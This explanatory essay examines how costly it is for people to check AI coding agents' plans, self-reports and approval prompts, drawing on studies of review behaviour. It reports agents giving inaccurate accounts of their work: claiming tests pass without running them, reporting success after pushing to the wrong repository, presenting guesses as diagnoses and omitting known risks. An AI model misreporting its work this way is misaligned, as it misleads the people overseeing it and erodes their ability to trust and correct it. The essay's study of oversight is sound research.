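# The cost of writing and the cost of checking AI agents' explanations

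## What does an AI agent's explanation contain, and what does checking it involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Here, an explanation means anything an agent writes about what it will do, what it did, or why. It may be a plan written before the agent starts, a comment on a step along the way, or a final message telling the user what it did. Most of the examples below come from coding agents, which write and repair software, because researchers have large public collections of their sessions.

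People rely on these texts because they don't watch the work. A developer hands an agent a job, does something else, then reads its message and decides whether to accept the result. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act relies on a similar reader, since it requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as perhaps the final safeguard against their risks. One natural way to provide this safeguard is to allow an agent to do only what its overseer can explain or has approved.

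That rule adds little beyond a signature if the overseer can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses an account in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change what happens, self-control, fitting intentions, and "epistemic access", which is roughly being in a position to know what is going on. Approval buttons give the overseer the power to change what happens, but she still has to find out what is going on herself. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) write in *Research with AI Agents* that in science and medicine, only people who are able to check can bear responsibility.

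### One repair and its records

The running example is a real session described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). A developer's server produces errors about missing database tables. The agent edits the code so that the server calls a routine to create the tables, and assures the developer that the tables will now exist before other parts of the program query them. The developer restarts the server and gets the same errors. The agent looks at the routine again only when challenged. The routine discards every piece of SQL (the database command language) it receives, because each piece begins with a comment, so the agent's edit created no tables.

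A session like this can leave five records. In the table, the self-report paraphrases the real one and the other entries are illustrative.

| Record | Who writes it | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it acts | Read the startup code, add the table creation, check the build |
| Approval prompt | The surrounding software, around an action the agent proposes | Allow this edit to the startup file? |
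| Log | The surrounding software, as each action happens | Read file; edit file; run build |
| Trace | The interface, partly from the agent's own text | "Added table creation", with the edit folded away underneath |
| Self-report | The agent, in its closing message | The tables will now exist before anything queries them |

The plan and the approval prompt both reach a reviewer before the agent acts, so the reviewer can still stop it. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, describes both. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes, but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user can approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it and still review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement for that company's coding agent. An approval prompt asks a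 person to allow only one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Interactive sessions now start by default in a different mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place.

The agent describes its own work in the plan and in the self-report, which is the closing message about what it did and what resulted. The log comes from software that records each action as it happens, so a reader can check the plan and self-report against it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) build their whole method on this difference in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*.

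*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses "trace" for everything an interface shows about an agent's progress: planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. The agent writes much of this itself, so although a trace looks like a log, its statements need checking. In one of the study's sessions, a participant was using a browsing agent to order a pizza and some sides. The participant read on the screen that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser had gained only two.

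### Truth, completeness and justification

Checking an explanation means finding out whether each statement in it is true, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether its reasons justify the agent's action. The checking cost is the time and skill this takes the reviewer.

The most familiar check is for truth. The reader breaks the explanation into claims, each a single checkable statement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from the self-reports in a collection of real coding sessions. About 63% were claims that the agent had taken some action, and 5% were claims that it had not. The remaining 32% were outcome claims, such as "all tests pass" or "the bug is fixed".

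A claim about an action is fairly easy to check. If the agent wrote that it committed a merge, the log should contain the commit. A claim about an outcome is harder to check, because the reader has to find an action in the log that established the result. In one session, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent had written "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, without running any tests.

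An agent can also run a genuine check that doesn't support the claim it makes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the branch the user wanted updated never received the changes. Another agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but was still running the old version. A reviewer who only glanced at either session would have found all the usual signs of good work, and those signs were real.

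In a separate sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sessions come from public repositories whose developers had opted into logging, so the rate inside companies could well differ.

A reader checking whether an explanation is true can at least start from its claims, but nothing in it shows where to look for what it omits. Every sentence can be true while the explanation leaves out the one fact that would have changed the decision. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on Django, a widely used web framework, that identified a risk but never conveyed it in its progress reports. With certain custom user accounts, a person who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could hit a server error instead of being logged out. Xu and colleagues then asked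 AI models acting as readers the same question about the risk. The reader answered correctly three times out of three when given the full record of the session, but never when given only the reports.

Reading those reports more carefully would not have helped. Completeness is the hardest of the three checks because the reader has to work from the log rather than the explanation. She has to go through what happened and decide whether she would have wanted to be told about each event. Lotz and Wenzel judge the step-by-step records of complex agents too long for people to review, and checking completeness depends on those records more than the other two checks do.

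Counting omissions also doesn't show whether a report leaves out anything important. Omission is measured as the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to, and it is normally very high (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports referred to about one action in eleven). Most of the omitted actions are routine, such as opening a file or listing a folder, and nobody wants them in the report, so someone who understands the task has to pick out the few omissions that matter. Even when a report mentions an action, it may not give enough detail. In another Django session, the agent's report referred to a test with a fake database program but did not identify the two test scripts the agent had written or explain what each one covered.

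Even a full log of an agent's actions leaves out what the agent failed to do. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, the agent mostly went wrong by not scrolling down to the appetizer section. A list of its actions would not show this omission, so the reviewer has to know what a proper search would have included.

In the justification check, the reviewer takes the facts as settled and judges whether they support the action, given what the user wanted. The stated reason in the running example, that the tables must exist before anything queries them, was good, so a reviewer who looked only at the reasoning would have approved the edit. In other cases, the reasoning is weak. Yang and colleagues describe an agent working on an app that played no sound. The agent wrote that the cause was a particular audio function, which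 it said produces a stream with no audio, but nothing it had observed singled out that function. The agent had presented a guess as a diagnosis, and a developer who accepted it might have tried to repair the wrong component.

People are not very good at rejecting a wrong answer when the agent's process looks reasonable. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Accepting an AI system's wrong output is usually called overreliance. It can also happen when people don't look at the process at all, but these participants had looked at it and approved of it.

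The reasons an agent gives may not be what produced its action, and none of the three checks addresses this problem. Lotz and Wenzel cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which language models' answers followed social biases that their written reasoning never mentioned. This may not matter much to a reviewer judging a single edit, since the edit is good or bad whatever led to it, but it matters a good deal if she wants to use the stated reasons to predict what the agent will do next time.

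### When is review meaningful?

Checking ends in a verdict to approve or reject. Counting correct verdicts is a bad way to score a reviewer, though it is the obvious one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 970 are fine and 30 are wrong. Here is how four imaginary reviewers would do.

| Reviewer | Wrong actions rejected (of 30) | Right actions rejected (of 970) | Verdicts that are correct |
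|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 97.0% |
| Rejects every tenth action unread | 3 | 97 | 87.6% |
| Reads and checks | 24 | 97 | 89.7% |
| Rejects everything | 30 | 970 | 3.0% |

The reviewer who approves everything stops none of the 30 wrong actions but gets the best score, seven points higher than the reviewer who stops 24 of them by reading and checking.

Let *w* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions the reviewer rejects (the catch rate), and *f* the share of right actions she rejects. Her share of correct verdicts is (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *wc*. Approving everything scores 1 − *w*, so she beats it only if *wc* is larger than (1 − *w*)*f*. With 3% of actions wrong, she would have to be more than 32 times as likely to reject a wrong action as a right one. Almost no reviewer is that good, and the standard is unreasonable because the score counts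 a needless rejection as equal to wrongly approving the deletion of a database.

It makes more sense to measure separately how often a reviewer rejects wrong actions and how often she rejects right ones. Review is meaningful when the first rate is much higher than the second. The reviewer who reads and checks rejects 80% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones. The one who rejects every tenth action rejects 10% of each, so her verdicts carry no information about whether an action was right. Of the actions she approves, 3% are wrong, the same share as before review. Of those the careful reviewer approves, about 0.7% are wrong.

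The idea comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes the theory's central distinction between sensitivity (how well a detector separates signal from noise) and response bias (how readily it raises the alarm). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. A manager who tells reviewers to be stricter may only shift their bias, so that they reject more actions, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart.

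Official definitions of oversight support the same conclusion, though they don't give the rates. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when human involvement tangibly improves outcomes. Gaube and colleagues reserve their most demanding level for overseers who intervene when outputs are wrong and trust the system where it works well. A reviewer who approves everything meets neither standard, even if her score is good.

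It is therefore hard to tell from an approval rate alone how carefully people are checking. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They could be reading carefully and finding most commands harmless, or they could have stopped reading. Distinguishing between the two requires showing reviewers actions known to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

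## How much cheaper is it to write an explanation than to check one?

A 1,500-word closing message containing 20 claims costs about four cents to write with Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic sells for long coding jobs. AI companies charge for their models' work by the token, a fragment of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough rule of 0.75 English words per token, so the message is about 2,000 tokens long, and Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens.

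A reviewer then has to read the message. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At 240 words a minute, a round figure, reading the message takes six and a quarter minutes, which costs $6.25 if the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. If she also spends two minutes checking each claim, that adds 40 minutes and $40. Reading and checking the message cost $46.25 in total, more than 1,100 times as much as writing it.

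The $60 and the two minutes are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Writing | Checking | Ratio (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $0.04 | $46.25 | 1,160 to 1 |
| The text takes 2,700 tokens | $0.054 | $46.25 | 860 to 1 |
| Cheaper model, $0.50 per million tokens | $0.001 | $46.25 | 46,000 to 1 |
| Dearer model, $40 per million tokens | $0.08 | $46.25 | 580 to 1 |
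| The model also processes a 100,000-token session at full price | $0.44 | $46.25 | 105 to 1 |
| Reviewer costs $30 an hour | $0.04 | $23.13 | 580 to 1 |
| Each claim takes ten minutes | $0.04 | $206.25 | 5,200 to 1 |
| Reviewer reads the message and checks nothing | $0.04 | $6.25 | 160 to 1 |

The second row is probably more accurate than the first, because Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. The two model prices are the lowest and highest among the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview*; some older models cost more.

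Reading speed makes little difference. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, according to Brysbaert, and that range changes the total by less than two and a half minutes either way. A reviewer reading to catch mistakes may well be slower than average, but even at 138 words a minute, an older estimate that Brysbaert cites for people memorising a text, she would finish in eleven minutes.

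Checking an agent's explanation costs more than writing it, even if the cost of writing includes the work the agent had to do first. Anthropic calculates that a one-hour coding session with Opus 5, an earlier and more expensive model, costs about 70 cents. That would pay for 42 seconds of the reviewer's time, and checking the message costs about 66 times as much as the whole session.

The ratio is a poor guide to workload, though. Switching to the cheapest model makes the ratio forty times larger, but the reviewer still spends 46 minutes checking.

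### Where the reviewer's time goes

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks down the work of checking a scientific paper. The reader identifies the main claims, finds the evidence for each and recovers the assumptions, including those the author never wrote down. She then checks whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the methods suit the question, and what limitations or contradictions qualify the answer. Most of this carries over to an agent's message, and the reviewer's time can be written as

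*T* = *W*/*r* + *n*(*l* + *t*) + *D* + *M*

where *W* is the number of words, *r* the reading rate and *n* the number of claims. For each claim, *l* is the time to locate the evidence and *t* the time to test the claim against it. *D* is the time spent following dependencies between claims, and *M* is the time spent searching for what is missing. The worked example sets *l* + *t* at two minutes and leaves out *D* and *M* altogether, so it is on the low side.

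Checking times also vary widely around the two-minute average. If the 20 claims followed the mix that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in real self-reports, about 13 would be claims that the agent took some action, and most of the other seven would be claims about outcomes. Suppose the reviewer can look up an action in the log in 30 seconds but needs five minutes for each of the others. The total barely changes, at 41.5 minutes, but the reviewer spends 35 of those minutes on just seven claims.

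A reviewer has to check how claims depend on each other, because a true claim can be useless if it relies on a false one. An agent might write that a function caused a crash and that its edit removes the function. If the function didn't cause the crash, the second claim is still true, but the crash will return. An explanation with 20 claims has 190 possible pairs, and the reviewer has to work out which are related, even though most aren't.

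Ma attributes much of this effort to prose. An author understands how a set of claims, evidence and assumptions connect, but writes them out as linear text and leaves each reader to reconstruct the connections. With AI-written text, the author can skip working out the connections and have the system produce only the prose. A reviewer could then spend a long time looking for reasoning that never existed.

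The time it takes to find omissions depends more on the length of the log than on the length of the message. If a self-report covers one action in eleven, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, a message that covers 20 actions leaves out about 200. Spending ten seconds on each omitted action adds 33 minutes and raises the ratio to almost 2,000 to 1.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues of two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. The systems sometimes picked favourable datasets, or selected results after seeing them. Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect these faults, and someone who read only the finished paper could easily miss them.

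The cost of checking also recurs for each person who relies on the message. Ma points out that the author organises an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. If a reviewer, a security specialist and two later maintainers all check the same message, they spend $185 between them on a text that cost four cents to write. The other three could save most of this by relying on the first reviewer's verdict, but then they need a reason to think that she checked.

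### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Some claims take almost no effort to check. Lotz and Wenzel expect the greatest efficiency gains from agents where someone can specify the right behaviour in advance and test for it automatically. The running example had such a test, since restarting the server was enough to expose the missing tables. Finding the fault by reading would have meant following the code into the routine the edit called.

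A test like this also saves each reader from repeating the whole check, because anyone can rerun it. The remaining work is deciding whether it tests the right thing, which Lotz and Wenzel leave to people, particularly when the agent wrote the test.

A good enough check of the result can make the explanation unnecessary. Mo gives the example of a collaboration in knot theory, in which neural networks picked out patterns that suggested conjectures and mathematicians then proved theorems. Nobody had to understand or check an explanation of how the networks had found the patterns, though proving the theorems still took expert work.

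A link to a single source is the next best option. It removes most of *l*, the time spent locating evidence, but barely reduces *t*, the time spent testing the claim. Lotz and Wenzel report that for current models with web search, roughly a quarter to a half of citations lead to a real, relevant source that doesn't support the specific claim, so the reviewer still has to open the page and read it.

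Claims that call for judgement cost much more to check. If an agent writes that it chose the simplest repair, the reviewer can't verify this from the log and has to think of other repairs and compare them. Checks that need domain knowledge take longer and also cost more per hour. With a specialist at $200 an hour, the worked example costs $154 to check, nearly 4,000 times the cost of writing it. The reviewer also can't rely on last week's check. A hospital can validate a laboratory analyser once and then rely on it, as Lotz and Wenzel note, because its task stays fixed, whereas a research agent gets a different task with every request.

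Negative claims vary widely in how long they take to check. A reviewer can check "I changed no other files" in seconds, because the version-control system lists every changed file. Checking "Nothing else relies on the old behaviour" could take all afternoon. One counterexample would refute it, but a reviewer who hasn't found one has no obvious point at which to stop looking.

### Asking for more, and running more agents

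A reviewer who doubts a claim will naturally ask the agent to explain further. If it replies with another 1,500 words containing 20 more claims, the reply costs another four cents to write and takes her another 46 minutes to check. She also has to check whether the two messages agree, and the number of possible pairs of claims has risen from 190 to 780. She may still not have tested the claim she doubted. In the running example, a longer defence of the edit could have been sound throughout and still not shown that the edit didn't work.

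Some requests do make the reviewer's task smaller. If she asks which command in the log ran the tests, the answer is one line long and saves her a search. Asking for an assumption that the agent left out also helps because, as Ma observes, a verifier can't easily check what the author hasn't recorded. She can judge any request by whether the answer will replace some of her work or only give her more to read.

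Running agents in parallel adds to both the writing and the checking without changing the ratio between them. Ten agents that each finish a job every hour produce 80 messages in an eight-hour day. Writing them costs $3.20, while checking them takes about 62 hours, which is full-time work for almost eight people. Ma makes the same point about science as a whole, where filtering works only while the effort of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the community can manage. The messages may also need to be checked against one another, because two agents can accurately describe edits that conflict.

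Mo expects the gap to widen. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues and people's capacity to check stays flat, Mo calculates that the gap could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This assumes that a job twice as long takes twice as long to check. That may be roughly right for someone reading the log, but a test such as restarting a server takes the same time whether the agent worked for an hour or a week. The calculation is therefore best read as a warning about work that has no such test.

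### People write unchecked explanations too

A developer can type "tested locally" in two seconds without having tested anything. Colleagues often trust such statements, and the software usually still gets built. An agent can write a claim this short faster than a developer can, but the time saved is too small to matter.

A long message can cost more to write than to check, as the 1,500-word message does if a person paid $60 an hour needs an hour to write it. A reader could reasonably take a long, specific account as a sign that its author had done some work, since inventing one would also have taken effort. Ma argues that in science this cost served as a rough filter for unreliable work, and that AI has weakened the filter without making verification comparably cheaper. In October 2025, a leading preprint server had to replace this filter for computer science survey articles by requiring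 them to pass peer review before it would accept them, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write.

Mo recalls the 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies and got statistically significant results in only 36% of the replications. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original researchers were careless, but it does suggest that even papers with named authors and a lot of work behind them can be wrong quite often. The objection is at least right that nobody should compare agents with an imaginary past in which readers checked everything.

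But effort was only one of the restraints on people, and the others apply to short claims as well as long ones. People can't fully account for their own reasoning either, so Mo asks why scientists accept one another's explanations. Mo answers that unreliable colleagues lose credibility, the community can exclude those who commit misconduct, and anyone can ask follow-up questions. Mo thinks none of these restraints apply to agents.

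This claim is too strong for questions, because a reviewer can ask an agent as many as she likes, at any hour, and some of the answers will point her to evidence. But an agent has no career to damage, so it faces no penalty for a wrong answer. If a colleague says she ran the tests and people find out she didn't, they will read her next report more closely, and she knows this when she writes.

The company behind the agent has a reputation, and its customers can leave. But that reputation reflects an average over a vast number of messages, so a reviewer can infer little from it about any single message. If the average error rate were close to the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, reviewers would have reason to check every message.

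Mo proposes that papers name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This would restore the threat of sanctions and a damaged reputation, but the person facing them would not have done the work and would need the 46 minutes to find out what they were vouching for.

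## When does a reviewer stop checking?

A reviewer can have good reason not to spend $46 checking a message. If she accepts it unchecked, her expected loss is *pL*, where *p* is the chance that it contains a serious error and *L* is the loss if the error gets through. If she checks it, she pays the checking cost *C*, and an error still gets past her with probability *p*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that checking finds it. Checking is therefore worth it when

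*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose an error in the 1,500-word message would cost $1,000 and the $46 check has a 50% chance of finding it. Checking is cheaper than accepting every message unread only if more than 9.2% of such messages contain a serious error. The table applies this rule to other checks, with illustrative losses and chances of finding the error.

| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the error | Loss | Pays above an error rate of |
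|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message and check its claims | $46 | 50% | $1,000 | 9.2% |
| The same, with a larger loss | $46 | 50% | $10,000 | 0.92% |
| Read the message and check nothing | $6.25 | 5% | $1,000 | 12.5% |
| Restart the server and look for errors | $1 | 90% | $1,000 | 0.11% |
| Read one approval prompt for ten seconds | $0.17 | 50% | $1,000 | 0.03% |

Reading without checking takes little effort but finds few problems. Some approval prompts also reveal little to a user who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but permits whatever code the script contains. A developer can't learn from that prompt what the script will do to her files. In the same study, user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents causing file problems. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on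 automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in 37% of reports. At that rate, the full check saves money only if an error costs more than about $250 on average, and many of those errors probably cost less.

### Five experiments with mazes

Reviewers may roughly weigh the effort of checking against its benefit before clicking "approve", even if they never calculate it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people make this trade-off when they decide how much to engage with a task, often without being aware of it. They tested this with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed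 its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether a highlighted route came with the suggestion | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 | Whether the route was highlighted or written out ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
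| 3 | 286 | How obvious the display made a wrong route | The more obvious the error, the lower the overreliance |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | The pay people would give up to have an explanation | They gave up more for help with harder mazes, and more for highlighted routes than written ones |

The second and third studies reused data from earlier participants, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 731.

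Most of the results fit the account. In a small maze, finding the exit is about as easy as following the highlighted route, so the route saves no effort. In a large maze, it saves a lot. Written directions were no better than no explanation, because the reader had to trace each one on the maze. In the third study, one display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it. The highlighted route also didn't help in medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to.

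Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same idea to explain why many earlier studies found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In some, the task was easy enough for people to do themselves, such as deciding whether a film review was favourable. In others, the explanation was about as hard to follow as the task. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos compares this to a professor who does something complicated and then explains it in a complicated way. This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after the earlier results were known and didn't rerun the old experiments with easier explanations.

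Checking a long self-report is much like checking the written maze directions, since the reviewer has to match each sentence to something in the log. It can also be harder, because a wrong route always crossed a wall that a careful person could find. The agent in the running example gave a sound reason for an edit that created no tables, and its message contained no comparable error. The mazes were also low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, so the size of the effects may not be the same for developers at work.

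### What users approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

Many users have also decided in advance not to check whole classes of actions, so they see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. For 5% of users the rule covered every command, and for another 43% it covered programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

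Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to find out whether people read the prompts they do see. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The automated classifier behind Claude Code's default mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

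Even early in a session, testers rejected few of the dangerous commands. How well they were reviewing also depends on how often they rejected safe commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, as users do with prompts in general, they were nearly six times as likely to reject a dangerous command as a safe one early in a session, and less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

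The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers at work. Anthropic was studying its own product and published the result while making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a deleted database would not have hurt them, and the cost-benefit rule predicts little checking in that case. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The prompts also showed commands rather than long explanations, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people review a 1,500-word message.

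Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. But users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts on his blog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

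### Why do people reject plans but not prompts?

The gap between 39% and 3% shows that Claude Code users don't approve everything. They regularly push back when the agent proposes a plan, so general laziness or blind trust can't fully explain the 97%.

A higher rejection rate for plans than for commands doesn't show that users review plans well. Nobody planted faulty plans and counted how many of them users rejected, as Anthropic did with commands. Plans may need changing more often. A user can also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has remembered something she forgot to ask for, and she loses very little by sending it back because the agent hasn't started work.

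The cost-benefit rule predicts a gap like this. Suppose a plan takes two minutes to read, a third of plans are wrong, and reading catches most of the faults. If the developer's time is worth $1 a minute and a bad plan wastes an hour of it, reading the plan costs $2 and saves well over $10 on average. Suppose also that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and would cause a $1,000 loss. Reading a prompt for ten seconds costs 17 cents and saves about five cents on average. The developer would be right to read the plans and approve the prompts without reading them, at least until a prompt could cause a much larger loss.

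In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they watched four software engineers use a coding agent for a small job, writing a script that copied data between Excel files. Three of the four read the agent's plan closely. Once the agent began producing code, two looked away from the screen, and another said "I'm not reading all of that" when the results appeared.

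The engineers then checked the Excel file, which was much easier than checking the code, and stopped when it looked right. One found inconsistencies and kept correcting the agent until they were gone. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did. Forgetting the number of functions doesn't make someone a bad reviewer, but an engineer who can't say what the first function does is relying on the one file she tested. Four people at one company are too few to establish how common this is.

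Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at the researchers' own company, a large technology firm. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and afterwards they relied on quick substitutes for a full review. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and "eyeballed" the output and summaries for anything odd.

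These spot checks vary a good deal in quality. One developer checked the code itself by looking through the method signatures (the lines that name each piece of code and its inputs) and questioning any that seemed unnecessary. The developer also checked whether the agent's work matched the reasons it gave. The edit in the running example would have passed that second check, because it did exactly what the agent had said it would do. Reading the agent's plan is also a weak substitute for checking the code, since the plan is written before the work and can't record what happened.

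The developers also adjusted their effort to the job. They reviewed changes to large existing systems closely but let agents run freely on prototypes, as the cost-benefit rule would predict. The rule also predicts that people will check least where they know least, because checking there is slow and finds little, even though their ignorance doesn't make the agent any more likely to be right. One developer said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know.

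### Calculation or habit?

On the rival account, reviewers often don't make a choice. Automation bias is a tendency to go along with an automated system instead of looking for evidence against it. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that appears repeatedly. On this view, the fifty-first approval prompt gets less attention because it looks like the previous fifty, whatever the reviewer would lose by approving it. Similarly, practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts.

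The trouble is that a sensible reviewer would also relax after 50 harmless prompts, because she now has evidence that *p* is low. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with much more data in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period.

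Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more but kept inspecting as closely. I don't think this follows. If errors become rarer, each inspection catches fewer of them, so a reviewer who weighs the effort against the benefit should inspect less. Better code would also give her less to comment on. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out the rational explanation.

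Once a reviewer stops checking, she stops finding errors, and an error she hasn't found looks the same as correct work. Even if she is rational, her estimate of *p* can stay low while the true rate rises. To notice the change, she would need to check a few messages at random, including some that seem fine.

The two accounts differ on what happens when the stakes rise. A reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against its benefits should check more, while one acting from habit should check as much as before. The maze study with bonuses supports the first prediction. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found something closer to the opposite in a survey of 203 developers. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six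 of the seven types of action.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and review less closely, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't settle the matter, but it offers some evidence against the idea that reviewers check more simply because the stakes are higher.

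Researchers could also tell reviewers the true rate of dangerous commands at the start, so that a run of harmless prompts would teach them nothing. If their catch rate still fell over repeated prompts, learning couldn't explain the fall, although tiredness might. Changing the look of the prompt halfway through would help to distinguish tiredness from habituation, because a new design should make a habituated reviewer pay attention again but not a tired one. It shouldn't affect a reviewer who is only weighing whether checking is worth the effort, provided the new prompt is no easier to read.

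I suspect both accounts are partly right, and that people often make the calculation when they form the habit. For example, a developer might decide in her first week that most prompts aren't worth reading. By her third month, she skips them without noticing that she's making a decision, even when a prompt deserves ten seconds of her attention.

### Making people think first

If habit is the problem, an interface could interrupt it. A cognitive forcing function, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, makes someone stop and think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions with 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, workers picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

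Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked each ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
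| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Forcing helped on questions where the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on them with no AI. Over all the questions, the forcing designs made no difference, with 57% of ingredients correct with forcing and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with forcing, at roughly 67% against 72%. Gaining 19 points on wrong suggestions and losing about five on right ones is worthwhile if accepting an error has serious consequences, but it barely changes the overall score because right suggestions outnumber wrong ones by three to one.

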